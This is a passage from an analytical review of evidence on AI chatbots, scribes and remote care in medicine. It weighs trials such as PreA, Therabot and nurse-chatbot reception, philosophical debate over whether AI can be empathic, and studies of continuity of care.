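Unlike the AMIE study, a much larger study from China had a control group. Many patients there see a hospital specialist without a referral, so the specialist starts with no history and has only a few minutes with them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients on their phones and writes a report for the specialist.

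The trial involved 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA by themselves, use it with a staff member on hand, or see the specialist as usual. They analysed results for 2,069 people, about a fifth of whom were relatives or carers answering for a patient. In the usual-care group, the specialist received a report giving only the patient's age and sex.

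Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not. Patients then rated the visit from 1 to 5. The standardised mean differences below are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Patient's rating | PreA alone | Usual care | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of communication | 3.99 | 3.44 | 0.68 |
| Specialist's attentiveness | 3.87 | 3.36 | 0.54 |
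| Interpersonal regard | 4.02 | 3.43 | 0.65 |
| Satisfaction | 3.99 | 3.41 | 0.68 |

By the usual conversion, if you randomly picked one patient who had used PreA and one who had not, there would be about a 65% chance that the PreA user had rated the specialist as more attentive.

This result counts against the second step in the worry about impersonal care, that less human contact means less empathy. PreA cut time with the specialist by 29%, yet patients felt better treated. One likely reason is that the specialist already knew why they had come. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading PreA's report, compared with 4 seconds on the nearly empty report. A patient who hears a sensible first question may feel more attended to than one who spends two minutes of a four-minute visit explaining the basics.

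However, the patients knew whether they had used PreA, which could have influenced their ratings. Those who had just tried a new service may have felt that the hospital was making an effort and rated everything generously. That could explain part of the higher ratings, but not the shorter consultations. The specialists could also tell from the report which patients had used PreA, and may have behaved differently.

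The trial also can't separate the effect of AI from that of preparation, because patients in the usual-care group did not fill in a form or talk to a nurse first. A good paper questionnaire might have produced some of the same benefit, although it couldn't have followed up on patients' answers. Having staff on hand made no detectable difference, which suggests that patients could use PreA by themselves.

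Results from such short visits may not apply elsewhere. A little preparation can greatly improve a four-minute consultation. A family doctor who has 20 minutes and knows the patient has less to gain, and an AI summary could lead her to skip the open question that brings out the real problem. PreA patients also had more conversation in total, about three and a half minutes with the chatbot plus three with the specialist.

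Specialists in the trial probably spent some of the time they saved on extra patients. They saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues who did not take part. The comparison used matched pairs and was not randomised, and quicker specialists may have been more willing to join. Sauerbrei and colleagues' review had recorded the fear that health systems would use AI to fit in more patients. Patients in these hospitals still seem to have felt better treated, perhaps because they valued a prepared three-minute consultation more than an unprepared four-minute one.

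The trial's three main outcomes were consultation length, ease of communication and how useful the specialist found the report, none of which measures health. The researchers also compared specialists' notes and found no significant differences in the history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. If specialists made much the same decisions with and without PreA, any effect on health would have to come mainly from what patients did afterwards, such as following advice more closely. Like the AMIE researchers, Tao and colleagues excluded people with psychological disorders.

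Preparing patients instead of doctors may also help. In *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* (Cheng, 2026), patients who received AI summaries in everyday language before seeing a neurosurgeon described better interactions.

### What it takes to measure health

Researchers in Kenya measured patients' health in a trial where the AI advised clinicians but did not talk to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to use electronic records with or without AI assistance. The officers saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

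Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the raw rates slightly favoured the comparison group, the adjusted result is weak evidence of a benefit. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* concludes that the assistance was safe and that any benefit is probably modest.

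The trial shows how large a study of health outcomes has to be, though it is not evidence about empathy. A simple trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1.5%. Empathy would probably have a smaller effect, so even a trial the size of PreA's could easily miss it.

### AI in place of staff

Hospitals have a practical reason to hand some conversations to AI. Teaching patients face to face to manage a long-term illness takes a lot of clinicians' time, as Huang, Xin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education*. They randomly assigned adults with osteoporosis to a chatbot or to traditional health education. They describe the trial as formative, meaning it was designed to show whether the approach was workable and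 worth testing properly.

The best-known trial of this kind took place at a hospital reception desk in China, where nurses answer questions about where to go, which department to see and what to do about symptoms. In *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model*, Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 2,164 people to have their questions answered by nurses alone or by a chatbot working with nurses.

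Patients were more satisfied with the chatbot and nurse together than with nurses alone (3.91 compared with 3.39 out of 5, a standardized mean difference of about 0.5). They had to repeat a question in 3.2% of cases, compared with 14.4% with nurses alone, and showed negative emotions in 2.4% of visits, compared with 7.8%. The answers also scored higher for empathy (4.14 compared with 3.27), though these ratings came from people reading transcripts.

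The trial is limited evidence for replacing nurses, because a nurse supervised the chatbot and took over when its answer was uncertain. It showed that a nurse with a chatbot did better at this reception desk than a nurse without one. Reception is also an unusual test of empathy. A patient who wants to know where to have a blood test probably cares most about a quick, clear answer, and a nurse who has answered the same question 50 times that morning may sound impatient. The same patient may not prefer a chatbot while waiting for the result.

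Wan and colleagues did not test whether anyone's health improved. A wrong answer at reception could harm a patient, for instance by sending someone with chest pain to the wrong department, but such mistakes are rare and would not show up in satisfaction scores.

### AI as the treatment

Therapy is where a chatbot comes closest to replacing the human relationship. Researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States designed the chatbot Therabot to provide psychotherapy. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or who were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half could use Therabot for four weeks, and the others went on a waiting list.

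This trial did measure health, using symptoms that participants reported on questionnaires. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group, on a scale from 0 to 27. Anxiety and concerns about weight and eating also improved more with Therabot. The standardized mean differences ranged from about 0.6 to 0.9, so a random Therabot user had roughly a 67% to 74% chance of improving more than a random person on the waiting list.

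The waiting-list group improved by 2.6 points. People often join a trial when they feel especially bad, and many then get somewhat better without treatment. If the trial had lacked a control group, as AMIE's study did, all 6.1 points of improvement would have seemed to come from Therabot, but only about 3.5 can be attributed to having access to it.

A waiting list is also a weak comparison. People on it know they are not getting treatment, which may discourage them, and some may put off seeking other help because they expect to get Therabot later. People using the chatbot expect to improve and spend time writing about their problems, which might help a little regardless of its replies. Comparing Therabot with a general-purpose chatbot or a good self-help book would show how much its own replies contribute.

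The trial's most important limitation for the question of lost empathy is that it did not compare Therabot with a human therapist. Therabot lowered depression scores by about 6 points, 3.5 more than the waiting list. If a therapist would have lowered them by 10 points, Therabot would be far worse than a therapist, but the trial's figures would be the same as if the two were equally effective. The studies of video therapy are more informative on this question because they compared it with in-person therapy.

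For many people, though, the realistic alternative is a waiting list. This trial suggests that, at least over a few weeks, a chatbot is better than nothing for someone who can't afford a therapist or faces months of delay. But the result would be a poor reason for a clinic to dismiss its therapists.

Participants also rated their therapeutic alliance with Therabot, on average, about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. But the ratings for human therapists came from earlier studies of other patients, so differences between the groups could hide a stronger or weaker alliance with Therabot. People who volunteer to try a therapy chatbot may also be unusually likely to bond with one. Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average, which is consistent with a strong alliance but could also be an early sign of dependence.

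Therabot's users still had some human care. Brodeur and colleagues note that staff monitored all of the chatbot's responses and contacted participants if a reply was inappropriate or there was an immediate safety concern. Ordinary chatbots usually have no staff who do this.

### Do patients who use AI trust their doctors more?

Many patients use chatbots on their own, without a clinic offering them one. *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI* (Sim, 2026) describes people using ChatGPT and similar tools to research symptoms, interpret test results and explore treatments. *‘That’s what ChatGPT told me’* (Jeffries, 2026) reports that doctors at the Mayo Clinic and Cedars-Sinai are adapting to patients who arrive with answers from these tools. In the Boston study, almost a quarter of patients had already used a chatbot for their own health.

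Patients who ask AI about their health appear to trust their doctors more, according to a study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* summarised in *Patients using AI trust their doctors more* (Yesil, 2026). The researchers interviewed 48 adults in China and surveyed 546 who had used generative AI for health questions. Doctors might expect AI use to undermine trust, because a patient with a confident answer from a machine may be quicker to doubt a human one.

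That headline goes beyond the data. Everyone in the survey used AI, so the researchers couldn't compare users with non-users. Users who thought more highly of the AI were more likely to say it had helped them confirm and understand their doctor's diagnosis, and those who said this tended to trust their doctor more.

The researchers examined two routes from ratings of the AI to trust, one through confirming the diagnosis and one through understanding it. A rating one unit higher went with 0.69 units more confirmation, and each unit of confirmation went with 0.15 units more trust. Multiplying the two gives about 0.10 units more trust through confirmation for each unit of rating. The same calculation for understanding gives 0.13 (0.65 × 0.20). Both effects are distinguishable from zero but small.

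Multiplying the links gives the size of an effect only if each link is causal and runs in the assumed direction. As in the back pain study, the same people rated everything, and cause could run the other way. A patient who already trusts her doctor may think well of a chatbot that suggested the same diagnosis. The researchers also surveyed whoever was easy to recruit (a convenience sample). Yesil acknowledges the sampling problem but still writes that confirming and understanding a diagnosis "directly increased" trust.

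The CareBot experiment suggests that it also matters whether the AI agrees with the doctor. A survey that averages all patients together could miss a serious loss of trust among those whose chatbot disagreed with their doctor.

The PreA trial is better evidence that using AI before a visit can improve how patients see their doctor, because patients were randomly assigned to use it or not. But the trial measured attentiveness and regard, not trust, and the hospital's own chatbot sent its report to the specialist, so patient and specialist started from the same information. A patient who consults ChatGPT at home may bring information the doctor hasn't seen and disagrees with. Doctors in the Boston study said that patients who had looked up their symptoms with other online tools tended to bring conflicting scraps of information that didn't fit their case, while those who had talked to AMIE arrived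 with a clearer story and less anxiety.

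## Can a system that feels nothing give the empathy that care needs?

A system without feelings can probably give patients part of what they want from empathy, such as the sense that someone has understood their worry. But it can't care what happens to them or take responsibility for it, and in some situations patients need that care and responsibility most. People on both sides of this dispute mostly assume that today's AI has no emotions, but they disagree about whether that matters.

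### The case that it cannot

*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) argues that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". It accepts that AI may become good at recognising emotions, but maintains that clinical empathy is something different that no amount of computing power could produce.

Their argument starts from Jodi Halpern's account of attunement. An attuned clinician imagines how a situation feels to the patient, which may not be how she would feel in it. Changes in the patient's emotions guide her attention. If his voice tightens, she feels some of the tension and turns to what he has just said. According to Halpern and her co-authors, patients often test for attunement. For example, a patient says anxiously that a headache keeps coming back, and reveals more only if the doctor seems to grasp that it matters.

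Montemayor and colleagues argue that AI can't attend to a patient in this way. It can represent a hypothetical patient, apply a rule to the data about the real one, and infer what he probably feels. But people don't normally empathise by inference, just as, in an example the paper takes from Wittgenstein, they don't infer that they are sad from their own hanging head. They add that AI has no intention to help anyone, so it can pick out the right detail only by accident.

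The last step of the argument is the weakest. A smoke alarm doesn't want to save anyone, but it goes off in a fire because someone designed it to. Similarly, if a chatbot reliably asked how things were at home when a patient sounded anxious, that wouldn't be an accident. The paper also predates ChatGPT, and its description of AI as applying rules to a hypothetical patient fits today's chatbots poorly, since they respond to what a person has just written.

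Montemayor and colleagues also concede that whoever gives empathy "needs no qualitative states", meaning no particular inner feelings. Their case therefore doesn't depend on whether a machine could be conscious, but the concession is hard to reconcile with their claim that empathic attention is rooted in biological experience. If a doctor can empathise without feeling anything in particular, a lack of feeling can't be what stops AI from doing so. AI's lack of motive remains an objection, and it matters in practice. A doctor who wants her patient to recover may ring him about a late result even though no protocol requires it, whereas an AI system will do so only if its designers thought of it.

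The psychologist Anat Perry objects that AI gives up nothing when it expresses empathy, which may help to explain the AI label effect. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024), which Perry co-wrote, argues that people tend to save their limited empathy for those close to them, so receiving it shows that you matter to the person giving it. AI would respond as warmly to anybody, so its warmth doesn't show that you matter to it. Perry's conference abstract *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026) adds that people value empathy partly as a guide to how someone will treat them in future. It also reports experiments in which perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support.

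Perry's argument is more convincing because Perry identifies something a patient loses and doesn't rely on a disputed theory of attention. But the argument fits friendship better than medicine. A doctor is paid to see whoever is next on the list, so her attention doesn't show that this patient is special to her, but patients still value it.

The best-known official statement that AI cannot provide empathy is in Health Education England's *The Topol Review* (2019), which lists compassion and empathy among the "essential human skills that AI and computers cannot achieve". The line appears in a passage on training health service staff, which cites a source but gives no reasons. Elsewhere, the Review presents a mental health chatbot that checks people's words for emotion and suicidal thoughts as a promising use of AI, so it apparently does not treat detecting distress as enough for empathy.

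In their 2025 review, Howcroft and colleagues quote the claim as one about skills that AI "cannot replicate". Chatbots' high ratings count against that wording, but not against "cannot achieve". Whether AI can achieve empathy depends on what empathy includes.

### The case that feeling isn't needed

Healthcare's usual definition of empathy doesn't require clinicians to share a patient's feelings, so people who object that AI can't feel are holding it to a higher standard than clinicians. A GP may feel very little for her thirtieth patient of the day. If she still works out what is worrying him, tells him she understands and does something about it, most people would say she had treated him well.

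The usual definition still allows for some emotion, such as the concern that Howcroft and colleagues mention. AI can display concern, but the dispute is about whether displaying it is enough.

A second reply is that a patient can't observe his doctor's feelings directly, so they can affect him only through what she says and does. If a machine said and did the same things, he should benefit equally, provided he believed the same things about it. Montemayor and colleagues come close to accepting this when they write that the benefits require the patient to feel empathised with.

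The proviso about belief is a problem because patients who know they are talking to AI don't believe the same things as patients who think they are talking to a person. In the label experiments that the Harvard Business School AI Institute describes, the AI label mattered mainly when a reply claimed to share feelings or to care. *An Empathy Imitation Game*, by Howick, Morley and Floridi, proposes an empathy version of the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a human. A pass would show that AI can seem empathic when its identity is hidden, but clinics shouldn't hide it from patients.

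In *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) reply that beliefs about AI can change, citing an experiment in which people who were led to think an AI had caring motives found it more empathic. They also imagine an AI devoted to one person that grows closer to them over time, which would answer the complaint that AI treats everyone alike. But the experiment changed only what people believed about the AI's motives. A clinic that told patients its chatbot cared about them might get better ratings by misleading them.

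Tagesson and Stenseke also doubt that empathy has to be scarce to be valuable. In another study they cite, people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug someone from a different group. The people they hugged would hardly have felt cheated to learn that the huggers believed this. That is a fair point against treating scarcity as essential, but a hug still takes time and attention, even from someone who thinks empathy is unlimited.

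### Three patients

Some of this disagreement disappears when we ask what a particular patient needs. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) takes this approach, setting aside "true" empathy to ask which abilities each use of AI requires. A patient may need information, company, a sign that their situation has been understood, or a person who is answerable for what happens next.

Suppose a woman's cholesterol test is normal. She needs to know the result, what it means and when to have another test. If her father died of a heart attack, she might also like some acknowledgement that she was worried. AI can provide all of that, and a doctor's feelings about her cholesterol would add very little. Somebody has to be responsible if the laboratory mixed up the samples, but the clinic can take that responsibility without a doctor discussing the result with her.

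A woman who has just learned that she has breast cancer needs much more. AI could explain the diagnosis, and explain it again that evening when she is calmer. It might also word the news well, since people with cancer in an earlier study mostly preferred AI's short written statements to those of palliative care physicians. But *Existing Barriers Faced by and Future Design Recommendations for Direct-to-Consumer Health Care*, a review of consumer health apps, includes a study in which users found AI indifferent when it gave them complex news about a disease with no human present. Montemayor and colleagues cite research in which cancer patients who felt that their doctor empathised when breaking the news coped better afterwards and sought treatment and support groups more actively. That research doesn't show whether a chatbot could have the same effect.

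Company is harder for AI to supply. Howick points out that AI can't sit in silence with a dying patient, and in a text chat silence is just an empty screen. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues cite research showing that people call crisis helplines mainly to have someone to talk to. But the psychologist Desmond Ong told the Association for Psychological Science that an AI will reply at 2 a.m. and keep replying for as long as he needs. That may matter a lot to a frightened patient whose family is asleep, even if an AI is a poor substitute for a friend.

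The patient with cancer also needs someone to take charge of her treatment. An oncologist can promise to see her through it, and she can complain if he doesn't. *Why care resists coding*, a 2026 paper on the moral limits of medical AI, objects mainly to AI that replaces clinicians in dealing with patients, partly because AI has no role in which it can be held answerable. It objects less to AI that supports a clinician who remains responsible, which seems right here. A person should give the diagnosis, and AI can help with the questions that follow.

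The hardest case is a woman who says she bruised her wrist in a fall, when in fact her partner did it. Halpern's account suggests that she will tell the truth only to someone who notices her hesitation and responds to it. A chatbot that receives only her typed words would miss the hesitation, although software with a camera and microphone might detect it. But she may also be ashamed, and *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people often reveal more to virtual agents because they worry less about being judged. Participants in *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, were divided on this. One, discussing what people might struggle to tell a machine, found some topics hard to talk about because of past trauma. Another said, "I do not want to disclose certain things to a human doctor".

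After she talks, she may still need a safe place to stay, a record that her partner can't read and a check on whether any children are in danger. A chatbot can tell her where to find help, but a person has to take responsibility for arranging it. She may have told the chatbot because no person was listening, so sharing what she wrote without asking her would betray her confidence. But keeping it private may mean that she goes home to the same partner and nobody knows she is at risk. The chatbot could at least explain before she starts who will see what she writes, though some patients would then say nothing.

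### Objections that remain if outcomes are equal

Suppose that trials found patients did just as well with AI. Some people would still object to it on moral grounds.

One objection is that simulated empathy deceives patients. Montemayor and colleagues call it manipulative because it draws out a social response when nobody is at the other end. The Topol Review raised a similar concern and recommended that people should know whether they are communicating with a person or a machine. Inzlicht and colleagues, who praise empathic AI, also say that using it without telling people is dishonest.

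One way to avoid deceiving patients is to tell them they are talking to AI. Inzlicht and colleagues compare chatbots to characters in a television drama, who can move viewers even though the viewers know they are fictional. Montemayor and colleagues think disclosure is not enough, because calling the software empathic misleads the public even when everyone knows it is AI. They would accept something like a smart journal that helps people reflect on their emotions, as long as its name described what it does.

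Disclosure answers most of this objection, but what the chatbot says still matters. A chatbot can reasonably say "That sounds frightening", but "I'm heartbroken for you" is false even if the screen clearly says it's a machine. Disclosure also fails for people who can't understand or remember it. Someone with dementia may believe that a companion robot loves them, and be less lonely as a result. Montemayor and colleagues would prefer supervised visits from real pets, or AI that helps people connect with one another. Where neither is available, the choice is between letting someone take comfort in a false belief and leaving them lonely, and it isn't obvious that honesty should always take priority.

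Another objection is that being cared for by someone is valuable in itself. An article in Stuff (2024) argues that without recognition from another subject, a person in care is treated as a mere object. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a scoping review, found that 29 of 101 articles raised concerns about empathy or the lack of humanness. In one study it covers, a psychiatrist said that being offered a robot when seeking help would feel lonely.

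Defenders of AI can reply that human staff also treat patients as objects when they are rushed, and that some people would rather not have a stranger's concern. Tagesson and Stenseke add that empathy's value doesn't depend only on the recipient's attitude, since a parent's empathy is good for a child who doesn't recognise it. But by the same reasoning, a patient who feels fully cared for by a machine may still be missing something. The objection therefore still holds, though it doesn't show that human care outweighs everything else. A patient could value it and still choose a chatbot over a three-month wait.

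The last worry is that empathy will become a technical performance. Montemayor and colleagues fear that health systems short of money will pay for fewer hours of human care, and that people will stop expecting real empathy in response to suffering. Inzlicht and colleagues add that a machine's endless patience could make ordinary human kindness seem grudging. Clinicians might also lose the habit of empathising if software did it for them, much as drivers who rely on GPS may get worse at finding their way.

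But medicine had scripts and protocols long before chatbots, and Howick blames working conditions for making doctors robotic. Inzlicht and colleagues note that AI could instead help people correct their biases and express empathy better. Changes in expectations can also be improvements. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) discusses how technology can change moral standards, as contraception did for sexual morality. It also describes medicine's move from paternalism towards respect for patients' choices, which few patients would want to reverse. But that history doesn't guarantee that AI will change expectations for the better, especially if it is used mainly to save money.

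### What evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could test. They could randomly assign patients to a human interviewer or one they are told is artificial, and compare how many disclose abuse. They could follow patients for months to see whether recognition from AI still helps once they are used to it. Studies could also test whether clinicians who use drafted replies become worse at writing their own. There are already hints that people and software help in different ways. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues cite a study of therapist-supported online therapy in which patients' relationship with the program predicted how much their symptoms improved, while their relationship with the therapist predicted whether they continued the therapy.

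There are other disagreements that no trial could resolve. Whether "empathy" should include feeling is partly a choice about how to use the word, and a health service can decide what to offer patients without settling it. But the service must decide whether a comforting illusion is acceptable for someone with dementia, and how much longer patients should wait so that a person can care for them. Evidence can show the drawbacks of each choice, but people who agree on the drawbacks may still choose differently.

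## When does technology make care less personal, and for whom?

Technology tends to make care less personal when it replaces a clinician who knows the patient, but it can make care more personal when it takes over paperwork or brings another person into the consultation. People with complex illnesses and people who struggle with digital tools have the most to lose, while those who live far from a clinic or feel ashamed of their problem may benefit.

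Clinics can use video to add to a patient's relationship with their GP or to replace it. *The impact of remote care approaches on continuity in primary care* (Ladds, Khan and colleagues, 2023) describes consultations in which a patient with cancer sat with their GP at the practice while an oncologist joined by video. Both patients and doctors thought that care became better coordinated. Video replaces the relationship when a service uses it to connect the patient with a doctor they have never met and won't see again.

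Whether a tool adds to care or replaces part of it isn't always clear. In the PreA trial, a chatbot interview shortened visits to the specialist, yet patients found the specialist more attentive. What a tool replaces may matter more than how much contact time it removes.

### The same call with a different doctor

The best evidence that the same tool can have different effects comes from Ontario, Canada, where most remote visits are telephone calls. *Virtual Visits With Own Family Physician vs Outside Family Physician* (Lapointe-Shaw, Salahub and colleagues, 2023) compared 942,983 matched pairs of patients. In each pair, one patient had a remote visit with their own family doctor and the other had one with a doctor from outside the practice. Within a week, 2.0% of those who used their own doctor and 3.3% of those who used an outside doctor had gone to an emergency department, a difference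 of one patient in every 77. In a smaller comparison, 6.2% of patients who used commercial telemedicine clinics went to an emergency department within a week, compared with 2.1% of those who used their own doctor.

The study was not randomised, so the researchers checked for hidden differences between the groups by counting emergency visits for serious car accidents, which a telephone call with an unfamiliar doctor shouldn't cause. People who had talked to an outside doctor had 33% more of these visits (129 against 97), so the groups probably differed in ways that the matching missed. If the same bias inflated all emergency visits in the same proportion, the 66% excess would shrink to about 25%, though this correction is rough because there were few accidents.

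Remote care itself doesn't seem to be the problem. *Virtual Care and Emergency Department Use During the COVID-19 Pandemic* covered 13,820 Ontario family doctors and found that patients whose doctors gave a lot of care remotely did not have more emergency visits than patients whose doctors gave the least.

The difference may come from what happens after the call. According to *Characteristics and Health Care Use of Patients Attending Virtual Walk-in Clinics*, 11% of Ontarians who had a remote visit with a family doctor saw the same doctor in person within 30 days. Among patients of virtual walk-in clinics, which offer remote appointments on demand, the figure was 0.2%. A virtual walk-in doctor worried about a patient's stomach pain can't ask the patient to come in that afternoon, however kind she is, and may have to send the patient to hospital.

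### What happens to an hour saved?

Suppose a family doctor sees 15 patients in a six-hour clinic, spending 15 minutes with each and another 9 minutes on each patient's paperwork. New software cuts the paperwork to 5 minutes per patient, which saves an hour. These numbers are an illustration, and the saving is generous, since *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports a real saving of about 13 minutes per eight scheduled hours. The clinic could use the hour in several ways:

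| Use of the hour | Patients | Minutes with each | Total minutes with patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 15 | 15 | 225 |
| Doctor goes home an hour early | 15 | 15 | 225 |
| Longer visits | 15 | 19 | 285 |
| More visits of the same length | 18 | 15 | 270 |
| More visits, each shorter | 21 | 12 | 252 |

In a 19-minute appointment, a doctor has time to ask a man with headaches how things are at home. In 12 minutes, she may prescribe something for the headaches and never hear about the tablets he stopped taking. But if she has 18 appointments available, he may be seen this week instead of next, which could matter more if his blood pressure is dangerously high.

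In the last row, each patient gets three minutes less than before, but the doctor's total time with patients still rises from 225 to 252 minutes. A clinic could truthfully announce that AI had given doctors more time with patients even though every patient's visit was shorter. Minutes per patient are therefore a better measure than minutes per doctor.

Real clinics have used the time saved by AI scribes in different ways. In Singapore, observers timed nine clinicians during 169 consultations, some with an AI scribe and some without (Tan, 2026, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*). With the scribe, clinicians spent less time on notes and made eye contact for 77.1% of the consultation, compared with 69.6% without it. The length of consultations did not detectably change. This is direct evidence about attention, which the American surveys and time records lack, and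 it supports the idea that a scribe can improve a visit without lengthening it.

The study is small, and the observers presumably knew when the scribe was on. Of 39 patients surveyed, 27 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more, but the survey included only patients whose doctor had used the scribe. Tan concludes that scribes redirect effort towards patients rather than speeding up turnover. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a clinic that has just started using a scribe may not yet have changed its appointment schedule.

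At the University of California, San Francisco, doctors used some of the time saved by AI scribes to see extra patients. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 doctors who adopted a scribe with 867 who didn't. Adopters had 0.80 more visits a week (95% interval 0.05 to 1.56), although the hospital had not told them to see more people. They also billed slightly more per visit. The extra billing was worth about $3,044 a year per doctor, which gives a health system paying for the software a reason to prefer more appointments. Doctors chose whether to adopt a scribe, so the adopters may have been about to take on more work anyway.

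In *Artificial Intelligence in Patient-Centered Care*, Horvath and Lorincz (2026) also treat how health systems will use the freed time as a central question. In July and August 2025, they interviewed 20 people based in Hungary for 45 to 67 minutes each. The participants, chosen for their expertise, included doctors, managers, researchers, lawyers and AI developers. Horvath and Lorincz grouped the responses into themes, which they sorted into 8 factors at the level of national policy, 5 within institutions and 7 between individuals.

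The interviewees thought AI could make care more human by reducing paperwork, explaining results in plain language and organising a patient's history before a visit. They thought it would make care less human if managers introduced it mainly to cut costs, if consultations got shorter or if clinicians relied on it too much. One said that private patients who get little time with the doctor will be unhappy "even if the results are good". A less familiar concern in the study is about medical assistants, who act as witnesses and give patients personal help during consultations. Patients could lose that help if an efficiency drive treats the assistants as typists.

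Horvath and Lorincz conclude that AI's effect on care depends on how people regulate and use it. That is plausible and fits the evidence from Ontario and California, but the interviews can't demonstrate it. They record what experts expect, some of the experts had never used AI in their work, and none of the 20 interviewees took part as a patient. It is also conjecture that patients would do better if clinics spent the hour on longer visits rather than more visits.

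### Continuity as a separate route to harm

Continuity of care means seeing the same clinician over time. A digital service could score well for empathy in every consultation and still harm patients by giving them a different doctor each time, so loss of continuity is a separate concern from loss of empathy within consultations.

*Continuity of care with doctors* (Pereira Gray, Sidaway-Lee and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 22 studies from nine countries. In 18 of them, patients with greater continuity were significantly less likely to die during the study. The studies measured continuity and deaths too differently for the reviewers to calculate an average effect. *Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations* (Engström, André and colleagues, 2025) looked only at GPs and ordinary primary care patients. It concludes that higher continuity probably reduces premature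 deaths by 10% to 15%, based on four studies with 5.6 million people. It also concludes that higher continuity probably reduces hospital admissions by 10% to 15% and emergency visits by 10% to 20%.

Those figures are much more impressive than any from the trials of empathy, but every study in both reviews was observational. Engström and colleagues rate the certainty of their findings as moderate, which seems too high. A practice where patients always see the same GP may also be better staffed and organised. Causation could also run the other way, since a patient whose health is failing may see several unfamiliar doctors in the months before death.

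Researchers can reduce the second problem by measuring continuity first and counting deaths later. *Continuity and breaches in GP care and their associations with mortality* used Norwegian records of visits from 2013 to 2016 and deaths in 2017 and 2018. Among patients with COPD, a lung disease, those who saw their regular GP for less than a quarter of their COPD visits were 47% more likely to die than those who did for at least three-quarters. However, the sickest patients in 2016 were probably still the sickest in 2017, so this method doesn't remove the bias entirely.

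The result can also depend on how researchers define continuity. *The Association of Longitudinal and Interpersonal Continuity of Care* followed 1,219 older Americans. Those who reported the longest relationships with their doctor were less likely to die than those who reported the shortest. But higher continuity on seven measures calculated from insurance claims was associated with a higher risk of death. *Mortality and continuity of care* (Geroldinger, Sauter and colleagues, 2018) studied 51,717 people in Austria taking diabetes drugs. Continuity with GPs had no association with mortality, while continuity across all doctors was associated with more deaths. Perhaps some patients who saw few different doctors weren't getting the specialist care they needed.

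There is good reason to think some of the benefit is real. A doctor who has seen a patient many times can tell when the patient looks different from usual. Engström and colleagues cite evidence that repeated contact increases patients' trust, their adherence to prescriptions and GPs' empathy for them. They also cite a study in which patients needed eight consultations with the same GP to have an even chance of calling the relationship "deep". But a GP who is fond of a patient may put off a difficult subject and so delay a diagnosis.

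Researchers can hardly randomise people to keep or lose a doctor for decades. Pereira Gray and colleagues mention three randomised trials of continuity, which all found benefits over fairly short periods, but none measured deaths in a way that qualified for their review. Losing continuity probably harms some patients, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

### Do digital services break up continuity?

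Electronic consultations can make care less personal, but it depends on how the service assigns patients to doctors. In Norway, every resident is entitled to a regular GP, and electronic consultations connect patients with that GP. Delalic, Grøsland and colleagues (2024), in *Continuity of care in general practice in Norway*, found that patients had 62% of their consultations with their regular GP in 2006 and 64% in 2021. Electronic consultations rose from under 50,000 in February 2020 to more than 470,000 in March, and continuity increased in 2020. The researchers think electronic consultations are the likely reason.

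A chat service in Sweden worked less well for people with continuing problems. Patients interviewed for *Patients’ Experiences With Using a Digital Platform for Chat-Based Consultation* said it treated each contact as new, so they had to describe their whole health situation again even though the clinic already knew it. Some avoided this by keeping an old case open indefinitely.

*Digital first primary care in NHS England* describes a national policy of widening access through online forms, remote triage and video. It warns that results from the pandemic, when practices had to rush into remote care, can't be assumed to apply to a permanent redesign. Scuffell and Durbaba (2025), in *Patterns in GP appointment systems*, used data on 56 million appointments to sort 3,480 English practices into two groups. About a third of practices leaned towards same-day care, and these gave 33% of their appointments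 by telephone, compared with 18% in the others. A patient who takes the first available slot may well get whichever GP is free, but the appointment data don't show whether that happened.

Ladds and colleagues found only 15 studies of remote care and continuity, and very few of them measured continuity. Some patients reached their usual GP more easily by telephone. Others found that telephone triage and same-day booking made this harder. One older man with several conditions was told his GP was away, then rang every five minutes the next morning until the day's appointments had gone.

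The same review describes an evaluation of Babylon GP at Hand, a private company that offered NHS consultations. The service's users were mostly young, had few long-term health problems and chose it for speed. They rated the clinicians well for listening and concern, though the evaluation may have recruited unusually satisfied people. But one user with more complex needs said there was "nothing for long-term health management". Patients can evidently find a clinician kind without knowing them, and some don't need a longer relationship.

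### Who loses and who gains?

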